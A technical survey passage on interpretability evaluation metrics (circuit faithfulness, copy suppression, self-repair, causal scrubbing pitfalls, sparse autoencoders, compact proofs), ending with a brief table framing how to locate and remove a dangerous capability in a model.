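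GPT-2 small has a version of this arrangement. On the IOI task, a group of attention heads copies the right name to the output, and backup heads become more active when researchers ablate that group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the logit difference depends on each group. With the usual scoring method, the backups scored 0.74 and the main heads 0.14. When they held later components at their usual values and averaged over different choices of which ones to hold, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The usual method had therefore ranked the groups in the wrong order, though the backups evidently also contribute when nothing is ablated.

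Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure necessity directly, with a score they call *kill*:

$$\mathrm{Kill}(C)=\frac{m(N)-m(N\setminus C)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N\setminus C$ is the model with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. The silent backup in the example has a faithfulness ratio of 1 and a kill score of 0.

Removal tests also have weaknesses. Mueller and colleagues warn that removing only part of a circuit can ruin performance, so a large drop doesn't show that the circuit is complete. Removing a circuit may also break components that many tasks share. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. On the language model Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from a version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods at disabling four of five tasks. But on three tasks the score after subtraction was negative, meaning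 that removing the circuit damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target task.

Methods trained for sufficiency find different circuits from methods trained for necessity. JuntaLearner, developed by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, learns by ablating candidate circuits and looks for those whose removal does the most damage. Another method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns by ablating everything outside the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB. JuntaLearner scored better on kill, and its circuits also matched the full models much more closely. Its values of $1-\mathrm{CMD}$ summed to 9.1 out of a possible 12, compared with 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution. Matryoshka Attribution scored better on CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the models they came from.

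## Components that push against the right answer

Some components reduce the model's average loss on ordinary text even though they lower its score on the task under study. A component is therefore not necessarily a defect just because a circuit does better without it.

### Negative name mover heads

The best-known examples come from GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced by hand how this model does indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits.

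Three attention heads, the *name mover heads*, attend to the right name in the prompt and raise its logit. Two others, the *negative name mover heads* 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), also attend to the right name but lower its logit. To check that these two heads do this for names in general, Wang and colleagues passed single names through each head's output weights. In 98% of cases, the name was among the five tokens that the head would suppress most, compared with 12% for an average head.

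The circuit that Wang and colleagues built from 26 heads had an average logit difference of about 3.10. Removing head 11.10 raised it to 3.13, removing head 10.7 raised it to 3.27, and removing both raised it to 4.07, which is higher than in the full model. The joint effect is far larger than the sum of the separate effects, so ablating the heads one at a time badly understates how much they suppress the right name. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads might help the model "hedge", avoiding a very high loss when its prediction is wrong.

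### Copy suppression

A year later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. They found one main behaviour, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, including "war".

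On the names task, the name movers also predict a token copied from the prompt, and head 10.7 suppresses it in the same way, but here the copied token is always right.

McDougall and colleagues tested this account on the head's weights and on real text. In their analysis of the weights, 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary were among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them. For 95.7% of tokens, predicting the token makes the head attend to that same token more than to any other. On real text, they examined the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In a sample of those where ablating the head raised the loss, 80% were cases of copy suppression.

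To measure how much of the head they had explained, they ablated everything it does except copy suppression and compared the result with ablating its whole direct effect:

$$\text{share explained}=1-\frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence from the full model's predictions, and the share was 76.9%. Replacing $D$ with the change in average loss gave 82%, but in this measure errors in opposite directions cancel. Replacing it with the average *size* of the change in loss gave only 45%. This is lower than the KL figure because, when the right token is very improbable, the head can change the loss considerably by moving that token's logit while hardly changing the overall distribution. The claim that three quarters of this head has been explained therefore holds for matching the model's predictions, but the share is less than half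 for the loss on individual tokens.

Ablating the head raised the average loss on web text, so the head is useful overall, but only slightly. McDougall and colleagues don't state the size of the increase, but their plot shows the loss rising by roughly 0.01 from about 3.03. The head also hurt predictions on almost as many tokens as it helped. Hurting predictions on many tokens isn't unique to negative heads, since most heads in the last three layers did so on more than a quarter of tokens.

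Head 10.7 spreads the prediction over more tokens and makes the model less overconfident, whereas most heads do the opposite. McDougall and colleagues caution that this effect may be a by-product, and that the head may have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers.

### Why lower confidence can lower the loss

Suppose that copying an earlier token is right 80% of the time, that only two outcomes are possible, and that the model gives the copied token a probability of 0.99. With natural logarithms, its average cross-entropy loss is

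$$-0.8\ln 0.99-0.2\ln 0.01\approx 0.93$$

Now add a component that damps the prediction to 0.80:

$$-0.8\ln 0.80-0.2\ln 0.20\approx 0.50$$

More generally, if copying is right a fraction $r$ of the time and the model gives it probability $q$, the average loss is $-r\ln q-(1-r)\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest when $q=r$. Any component that lowers an overconfident $q$ toward $r$ therefore reduces the average loss, even though in this example it makes the prediction worse four times out of five.

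| Effect of the damping component | Copy is right (80%) | Copy is wrong (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit difference, right minus wrong | −3.21 | +3.21 | −1.93 |
| Reduction in loss | −0.21 | +3.00 | +0.43 |
| KL divergence from the full model if it is removed | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Change in accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average reduction in loss equals the KL divergence because the damped model predicts the true probabilities.

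Copying is correct on every prompt in the names task, so a component like head 10.7, which suppresses copying, gets a negative score there for logit difference, and would for task loss too. It gets a positive score for average loss over ordinary text, and a large score when the target is matching the model, because removing it changes the prediction. Given its negative score on the names task, CPR favours circuits that leave it out, while CMD penalises those circuits if they outperform the full model. A negative score on a hand-picked task is weaker evidence of a fault than a negative SAGE value, which covers the whole test distribution.

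### Neurons that flatten the prediction

Copy suppression lowers the logit of one token. A model can also become less confident by shrinking all its logits together. In the example above, dividing both logits by 3.3 would lower the top token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 without changing which token ranks first.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) how some neurons in the last layer do this. These *entropy neurons* (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is) have large output weights, but the final conversion to logits removes nearly all of their output, so they have almost no direct effect on any logit. Just before that conversion, however, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the activations by a scale that grows with their overall size. An active entropy neuron increases that size, so LayerNorm shrinks everything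 else, including the parts that determine the logits.

To separate this route from the direct one, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, once letting the scale change and once holding it at its original value. Write $h$ for the activations before normalisation and $s$ for the scale, with primes for their values after the ablation. The total and direct effects are

$$\mathrm{TE}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(h,s)-\ell(h',s')\big|,\qquad \mathrm{DE}=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(h,s)-\ell(h',s)\big|$$

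and $1-\mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$ is taken as the share of the effect that passes through LayerNorm. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. An analyst who scored these neurons by what they write to the logits would have dismissed them.

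Both formulas use only the size of the change in loss, so they don't show whether a neuron helps. Stolfo and colleagues tested this separately by capping the activity of one strong entropy neuron at its average. The neuron slightly raised the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly and prevented spikes in loss where the model was confidently wrong, as in the calculation. It was especially active on repeated passages, where copying is easy and confidence is high. Capping it there reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

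They also found *token frequency neurons*, which adjust confidence by moving the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies in the training data. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the true frequencies because the model on average overpredicts common tokens.

### Self-repair

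Output and loss attributions can also disagree because ablating a component changes what the rest of the network does. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads were the most important for the right answer when judged by what they write to the output.

Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text and found self-repair in many later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's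 original contribution.

Some self-repair happens without a backup component. Ablating a head, like pruning, tends to shrink the activations, so LayerNorm magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimated, with many caveats, that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Self-repair also comes from components that were opposing the head. If a later neuron cancels 70% of what a head writes, ablating the head also ends the cancellation, so the output loses only 30% of the head's contribution. Copy suppression works this way. On the names task, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are ablated.

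Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that opposition already present in the intact model is the key. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they turned it down in steps, from its normal level ($\lambda=1$) through no information ($\lambda=0$) to the level for the opposite verdict ($\lambda=-1$). They then measured how much each later unit $r$ supported the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

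$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and in 52 of those it was negative, so their support rose steadily as the main signal weakened. A backup that switches on only after serious damage would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three levels also predicted intermediate levels well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the names task showed the same linear pattern, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence that much apparent repair is the release of a standing counterweight. But it comes mainly from one task and from units selected because their weights favour or disfavour words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

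Some backups are easy to miss. *Slaying the Hydra* found backups ranked too high, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small ranked near the bottom on a different score when researchers ablated one head at a time. They ranked near the top when researchers scored heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed.

### Larger and newer models

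Suppression seems to matter less for the names task as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution.

| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal suppression of the right name, as a share of the logit difference | 25% | 5% |
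| Share of the 0.5 logits left after suppression eases | 27% | nearly 90% |
| Final fall in the logit difference | none (a rise of 0.05) | 0.38 |

The smaller model compensated completely for the ablation, while the larger one lost most of the heads' contribution. Ablation therefore measures these heads' direct contribution more accurately in the larger model. But Gupta and colleagues measured suppression in only two heads per model, so they may have missed suppression that is spread across more heads in the larger ones. The 12B model also still had backups. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected heads in it from responding to the ablation, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30 in a comparable test.

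Suppression can also help with the task. In Pythia models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies heads that improve performance on the names task by suppressing the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that when Llama-3-8B lists several answers to one question, such as the cities in a country, attention similarly suppresses the answers already given. Most heads in the models studied both promoted some tokens and suppressed others, so "negative head" describes a head's effect on a particular answer better than a type of head.

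Later work on confidence neurons supports the mechanism but limits what it explains. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examines versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm. In these versions, the neurons lose their route to the output and the model becomes overconfident. Ablating the three strongest in an ordinary GPT-2 Medium produced the same entropy as removing LayerNorm, but a difference in loss of about 0.06 remained, so other mechanisms must contribute. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds largely the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, so they can't account for the resulting change in confidence. Attention heads may matter more in current models. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) reports that intervening on selected heads in several language models reduced overconfident errors and lowered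 the loss on five multiple-choice benchmarks while accuracy held steady.

The argument for damping also depends on training with cross-entropy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts well-calibrated confidence for models trained that way and warns that reinforcement learning can break it. In the copying example, suppose reinforcement learning gives the model a reward of 1 for each right token and 0 for each wrong one, and the model picks tokens at random according to its probabilities. At a probability of 0.99 it is right 79.4% of the time, and at 0.80 only 68% of the time. The component that lowered the loss by 0.43 now lowers the reward, so its score changes sign even though its effect on the output is the same.

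## Testing an explanation: recovered loss or matching outputs

Copy suppression is an explanation of what one attention head does. Researchers test this kind of explanation by altering the model in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is true. They can then compare the model's average loss or its individual outputs before and after the change, and some false explanations pass one test but fail the other.

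### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a general test of this kind. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis in three parts: a graph of the model's computation that ends in the loss, a simpler graph of the steps the researcher thinks the model carries out, and a list of which part of the model performs each step.

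In one example, each input is three numbers with a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that part A of the model represents whether the first number is greater than 3, part B whether the second is, and part D whether at least one of them is. The third number and part C supposedly make no difference. The test then goes like this:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7) with the label "true".
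2. For D, draw a random input that should give D the same value. At least one of the first two numbers must be greater than 3, so (8, 0, 4) will do.
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 2, 1). For B, draw one that agrees on the second number, such as (1, 3, 9).
4. For C, draw any input at all.
5. Run each part on its own input, combine the results, and compute the loss against the reference input's label.
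6. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the losses.

If the hypothesis is right, D gets a yes from A and a no from B, so it should still represent a yes, as it did for (5, 6, 7). If the loss rises, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Perhaps A responds to the exact size of the first number, or C carries information that D uses.

The procedure makes every kind of swap that the hypothesis allows, all at once. A hypothesis that everything matters allows no swaps, so the model stays intact. At the other extreme, a hypothesis that nothing matters allows any output to be paired with any label. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so it usually has more chances to fail.

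Redwood Research takes the replacement activations from other inputs because zeros and averages can change the loss for incidental reasons. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a regression model that produces larger answers when one part is fixed at its average. Fixing that part raises the loss where the model's answers are already too high and lowers it where they are too low, but neither change means that the part carried relevant information. Zeroing a part can also trigger a backup, which makes the part look unimportant. An activation from another input is of a kind the rest of the network normally receives, so the backup stays off and the misleading information raises the loss.

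### Recovered loss and the bracket checker

Redwood Research summarises the result as *recovered loss*:

$$\text{recovered loss}=\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's average loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the labels are shuffled among the inputs. The formula has the same form as the faithfulness ratio for circuits but a different baseline. Shuffling the labels corresponds to the hypothesis that nothing matters. Shuffling keeps the model's guesses, including their confidence, and removes only their connection to the right answers.

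This baseline is very easy to beat if the model is confident. The researchers studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced, with every opening bracket matched by a closing one. They thought that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checks that, reading from right to left, opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. They tested this account in increasing detail. The row for a constant guess shows the result for a model that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of balanced strings in the data.

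| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss | Recovered loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matters (intact model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| What the three heads contribute | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, and how the first two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| What the three heads contribute, and how the third gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of the above | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
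| *Constant guess, for comparison* | *0.573* | *87%* | *74%* |
| Nothing matters (shuffled labels) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The full account recovers $(4.30-1.22)/(4.30-0.0003)$, or 72%, of the loss. A constant guess, which uses no information about the string, would score 87%. The shuffled baseline is high because the model is nearly certain of its answers. With shuffled labels it is wrong 39% of the time, and the average loss on those mistakes is about 11.

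One of the researchers acknowledged in a comment that the scrubbed model had a higher loss than a constant guess, and that they should have included the comparison. The researcher still defended the result, arguing that the scrubbed model's errors add a lot to its loss because it is still very confident, and that rescaling its confidence would probably bring its loss well below the constant's. The accuracy figures support this defence, since the scrubbed model is right on 82% of strings and a constant guess on 74%. Tao Lin, another member of the team, replied that they shouldn't expect anyone else to care about worse-than-constant numbers without extensive justification.

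The account seems to capture real information about how the model tells the strings apart, but 72% doesn't seem to be the share of the mechanism that the researchers have explained. One of the method's developers later admitted not knowing what the numbers mean. A result of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but it was unclear how useful a partly correct one would be. The same developer proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

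Recovered loss can also rise without the explanation getting better. When the researchers specified what the third head reads at each position in the string, an early version of the hypothesis scored 77%. They then split each reading into several pieces and drew the pieces from different inputs. This more specific hypothesis should have been harder to satisfy, but it scored 84%. The original readings contained signs of imbalance that the hypothesis had left out, and mixing pieces from several inputs diluted those signs. The researchers did not accept the improvement as legitimate, because the hypothesis also allowed drawing all the pieces from one input, which would have brought the score back to 77%.

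### False hypotheses with a perfect score

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small hand-written programs whose workings they knew. It worked well when the program was always right. For a program that added four digits in a certain order, a correct description had a scrubbed loss of zero, and descriptions that got more of the order wrong had higher losses. The method failed to reject false hypotheses when the program itself made mistakes.

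The simplest case uses two bits. The correct output is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The program returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit, so causal scrubbing can replace any input with another that has the same second bit.

| Input | Right answer | Program's answer | Original error | Possible replacements | Average error after swaps |
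|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00, 10 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01, 11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 00, 10 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01, 11 | 0.5 |

The swaps made the program worse on two inputs and better on the other two. These changes cancelled, so the average error stayed at 0.5 and the hypothesis passes. Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100% recovered loss, although the formula is undefined here because shuffled labels also give an error of 0.5, which makes both the numerator and the denominator zero. The program has no success to explain because it does no better than chance at XOR.

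Their second example doesn't have this problem. The input is a list of numbers, and the right answer is their sum. The last number is either $+1$ or $-1$, with even odds, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The program outputs the correct sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number makes no difference, so causal scrubbing can replace it with the last number from another list.

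| Swap | How often | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| $+1$ becomes $-1$ | 25% | 0 |
| $-1$ becomes $+1$ | 25% | 4 |

The average error is $0.5\times2+0.25\times0+0.25\times4=2$, the same as before. Shuffled labels give an error of 6.0, so recovered loss is $(6-2)/(6-2)=1$, which is a perfect score even though the hypothesis is false.

The exact cancellation depends on using absolute error. With squared error, the loss would rise from 4 to 6. But the shuffled baseline would be about 55.5 for lists of four numbers, so recovered loss would still be 96%. Few researchers would reject a hypothesis with that score.

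A false hypothesis can even make a model look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which a model is asked to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. A right guess scores 2 in easy rounds and 10 in hard ones, while a wrong guess scores $-1$ in easy rounds and $-20$ in hard ones. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model does best by guessing in easy rounds and declining in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points per round.

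Suppose someone hypothesises that the model gives the right answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing can then replace a hard round with any round that has the same hypothesised answer. Half the time, the replacement is an easy round in which the model happened to guess the hard round's correct bit. This raises the model's average in hard rounds from 0 to 5 points. Its average in easy rounds falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of the replacements are hard rounds in which the model declined to answer. The overall average is about 2.6, which is ten times too high and would make most people suspicious. In a larger hypothesis, however, a hidden gain like this could make up for a real loss elsewhere, and the total would look right.

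Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, suggested in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls* that causal scrubbing derives a prediction from a hypothesis. A failed prediction counts against the hypothesis, but a false hypothesis can also make true predictions. The appendix proposes a stricter test, in which an adversary adds details to the hypothesis and looks for any that change the loss. This would expose the hash game, but not the sums, where the average error stays at 2 however the adversary restricts the random swaps. Another commenter proposed always making the worst swap that the hypothesis allows, which would expose both. In the sums, replacing the last number of every list with $+1$ raises the average error to 3.

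### Should an explanation reproduce the noise?

Cancellation is possible because the test compares two averages. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on an input and $\ell_s$ is its loss after scrubbing, the usual comparison is the first of these, and one commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* proposed the second:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}[\ell_s]\,\big|\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\ell-\ell_s|\,\big]$$

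Scheurer and colleagues also recommend checking the loss on each input, which researchers at Redwood told them they had begun doing. Another commenter wanted to go further and compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's, which makes matching the model the target.

In an exchange about the appendix, preserved in *All of eca's Comments + Replies*, the forum user eca imagined a network that has learnt to compute $\sin x$. A researcher tests a hypothesis about it on unusual data where the right answer is always 0. Under the hypothesis, the scrubbed network computes $\cos x$. Over a full cycle, both functions have a mean squared error of 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers all of the loss even though it describes a different function.

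The table applies all three comparisons to the three examples.

| | XOR | Sum plus 2 | Sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of the change in loss | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Average size of the change in output | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 |

Comparing losses input by input is enough to reject all three hypotheses. But if scrubbing turned every sum that was 2 too high into one that was 2 too low, the error on each list would still be 2, and you would have to compare the outputs to detect the change. Similarly, moving probability from one wrong answer to another in a classifier leaves cross-entropy unchanged.

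LawrenceC, who co-wrote causal scrubbing, replied that the researcher in the sine example had asked the wrong question. Measuring error against zero means asking why the network does as badly as it does on this data, and a cosine would do equally badly. Someone who wants to know why the network predicts a sine should measure how far its outputs are from a sine. eca answered that in practice nobody knows in advance which function a network computes. But the network's own outputs are always available, even for unlabeled data.

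The main argument for average loss is that a model's outputs contain noise. According to the appendix, matching them all would mean explaining even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting. Suppose a model outputs the right answer plus interference of $+1$ or $-1$ from an unrelated feature. Its squared error is 1. A researcher explains how the model gets the right answer and treats the interference as unimportant, so causal scrubbing replaces the interference with its value on a random input. The squared error is still 1, so the hypothesis passes. But half of the outputs have changed by 2, so the mean squared distance from the original outputs is 2. Comparing outputs would therefore penalise an explanation that is right about everything except the noise.

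A defender of average loss made the same argument in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls*. We might want to understand why a model does well on test data so that we can judge whether it will do well on other data, and random interference is irrelevant to that. The commenter who wanted to compare outputs disagreed. If the hypothesis is that only the sign of an activation matters, doubling the activation should not change any output. If it does, the hypothesis is false, even if the average loss stays the same. A leftover piece of memorisation might do no net harm on the test data but ruin the model's answers on other data.

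The arithmetic shows why this reply is strong. A program that really does ignore the last number, adding up the others and then adding 2, has errors of 1 and 3 equally often, so its average error is 2, the same as the original program's. If the last number is $+10$ or $-10$ instead, the original program's error is still 2, but the other program's is 8 or 12, an average of 10. A researcher who had accepted the false hypothesis because of its perfect score would get the original program's error on these new inputs badly wrong.

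Average loss is then the right target for explaining average success on a fixed set of inputs, and the noise can stay unexplained. But researchers need to compare outputs to predict what a model will do on other inputs, even though the defender of average loss wanted to predict generalisation. The interference may well be harmless noise, but researchers have to show that, and comparing average losses can't distinguish noise from a mechanism whose effects happen to cancel. The choice matters in real models too, as the differing scores for McDougall and colleagues' account of copy suppression showed.

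Matching outputs has a blind spot of its own, which LawrenceC illustrated with a network that computes

$$f(x)=\sin x+\sin x-\sin x$$

in three separate components. A hypothesis that mentions only the first component reproduces every output and misses two thirds of the network. Whether causal scrubbing catches this depends on how it draws the random inputs. By default, unimportant components that feed into the same place share one random input $x'$, so they contribute $\sin x'-\sin x'=0$ and the hypothesis passes. If each has its own random input, they no longer cancel and the outputs change.

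### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers face the same choice when they use *sparse autoencoders* to make a layer's activations easier to read. An autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, usually called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. To find out how much the approximation leaves out, researchers substitute it for the original activation, run the rest of the model and measure the effect.

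Recovered loss is one measure, and its baseline is usually the model with the whole layer set to zero. Suppose a language model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the autoencoder in place, and 10 with the layer zeroed. The autoencoder then recovers $(10-3.2)/(10-3.0)$, or 97%, of the loss. Zeroing a layer can make a model's predictions much worse, so a high percentage is easy to reach, as it was for the bracket checker.

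The same loss looks much worse as equivalent training compute, the amount of computation that it would take to train an ordinary model to a loss of 3.2. If loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute, the answer is

$$\left(\frac{3.0}{3.2}\right)^{1/0.05}\approx0.28$$

or 28% of the original model's compute. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features in place performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. This measure has no arbitrary baseline, though it does need a reliable curve relating compute to loss. It is also still a measure of average success. A smaller model with a loss of 3.2 might make very different predictions from the large model with its autoencoder.

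KL divergence compares the two sets of predictions directly. If $p$ is the original model's prediction, $q$ is its prediction with the autoencoder in place, and $P$ is the true probability of each next token $y$, the increase in loss and the KL divergence are

$$\Delta L=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y P(y\mid x)\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)},\qquad
D=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

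The formulas differ only in the probabilities used for averaging, so they agree when the model predicts the true probabilities. This is the language-model version of the earlier result that SAGE and sensitivity analysis agree for the best possible predictor.

Recovered loss and KL divergence can disagree sharply when the model is overconfident. Suppose two next words are equally likely, but the model gives one a probability of 0.9. If the autoencoder loses whatever made the model so confident, that probability falls to 0.5. The loss drops by 0.51, which improves the average and could push recovered loss above 100%. The KL divergence is 0.37, because the autoencoder missed something the model does. KL divergence is the better measure for someone who wants to use the features to understand the model's mistakes.

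### Parameter decomposition

*Parameter decomposition*, a family of methods that researchers introduced in 2025, splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It has model matching built into its training. In the version known as stochastic parameter decomposition, each weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum of simple components $P_c$. For each input $x$, a small extra network estimates how important each component is, as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The method then scales the components by random amounts:

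$$W'(x)=\sum_c m_c(x)\,P_c,\qquad m_c(x)=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where each $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength, so the network's output shouldn't depend on it.

Training has three aims: the components should add up to the original weights, the network with scaled components should give the same output as the original network, and as few components as possible should be important for any one input. None of these aims involves the labels. A successful decomposition of the husky classifier would therefore mark the components that respond to snow as important both for a wolf in snow and for a husky in snow, where they cause the error.

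The random scaling also deals with LawrenceC's example. If the second and third components supposedly don't matter, they get separate random strengths $r_2$ and $r_3$, and the output becomes $(1+r_2-r_3)\sin x$. This differs from $\sin x$ unless $r_2 = r_3$, so training penalises the incomplete description. But as defenders of average loss warned, a decomposition must then reproduce the network's interference and overconfidence too, and it may need extra components to do so.

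### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Causal scrubbing samples swaps, so it can't guarantee anything about inputs that nobody tried, but the method in *Compact proofs* can. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues used their understanding of a small transformer, trained to find the largest number in a list, to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. ARC, which supported the work, describes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* the trade-off they found between a proof's length and the tightness of its bound. Running the model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. The shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs between these extremes use the network's structure to skip most of the checking.

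In an invented example, a model has to pick the largest of three numbers between 1 and 10. It gives the largest number one unit of attention, and each step down multiplies the attention by 0.6. If a number appears more than once, its attention adds up. The model answers with the number that has the most attention.

There are 1,000 possible lists. A short proof looks only at how often the largest number appears and how far below it the next one is:

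1. If the largest number appears two or three times, it has at least 2 units of attention. Any other number has at most 0.6, so the model is right. This covers 145 lists.
2. If it appears once and the others are at least 2 lower, they have at most $2\times0.6^2=0.72$ units between them, so the model is right. This covers 612 lists.
3. If it appears once and the next number is only 1 lower, the other two might have $2\times0.6=1.2$ units between them. The proof allows for this worst case and claims nothing about the remaining 243 lists.

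The model is therefore right on at least 757 lists. In fact it is wrong only on the 27 lists like 7, 6, 6 in which the two smaller numbers are equal and 1 below the largest. A slightly longer proof that also accounts for whether the smaller numbers are equal gives the exact number.

| Proof | What it considers | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Nothing | 0% |
| Short | How often the largest number appears, and the gap to the next | 75.7% |
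| Slightly longer | Also whether the two smaller numbers are equal | 97.3% |
| Brute force | All 1,000 lists | 97.3% |

A better understanding of the model gives a tighter bound for nearly the same amount of checking, so proof length and tightness together can measure how good a mechanistic explanation is. Lucky cancellation can't improve a proven bound as it can recovered loss, because the proof has to allow for the worst case wherever it hasn't shown that the model is right.

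Allowing for the worst case becomes a serious problem in larger networks. The parts of a network interact in many incidental ways, and a proof has to limit the harm each interaction could do, even if the effects mostly cancel in practice. These limits add up, so the bound gets looser. For this reason, ARC thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unrealistic, and is developing estimates that assume parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection.

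A bound on accuracy also gives very little information about wrong answers. The short proof leaves 243 lists open, although the model is right on 216 of them. Even the exact accuracy of 97.3% would be the same whatever wrong answers the model gave on the other 27. The mechanism determines those answers. For 7, 6, 6, the two sixes have 1.2 units of attention and the seven has 1, so the model answers 6. This claim about the model's output can be proved just as rigorously, but a proof about accuracy doesn't need to include it.

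## Locating a dangerous capability

A developer who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon may ask researchers to find and remove that capability. This request combines three questions, each with its own target quantity.

| Question | Target quantity |
|---|---|
| Does the model have the capability? | The best score that prompting or brief training can bring out |
| Which parts or training data produce it? | The loss on the answers brought out in this way, or a measurement inside the model |
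| What change would remove it? | The score after the change and after an attempt to undo it |

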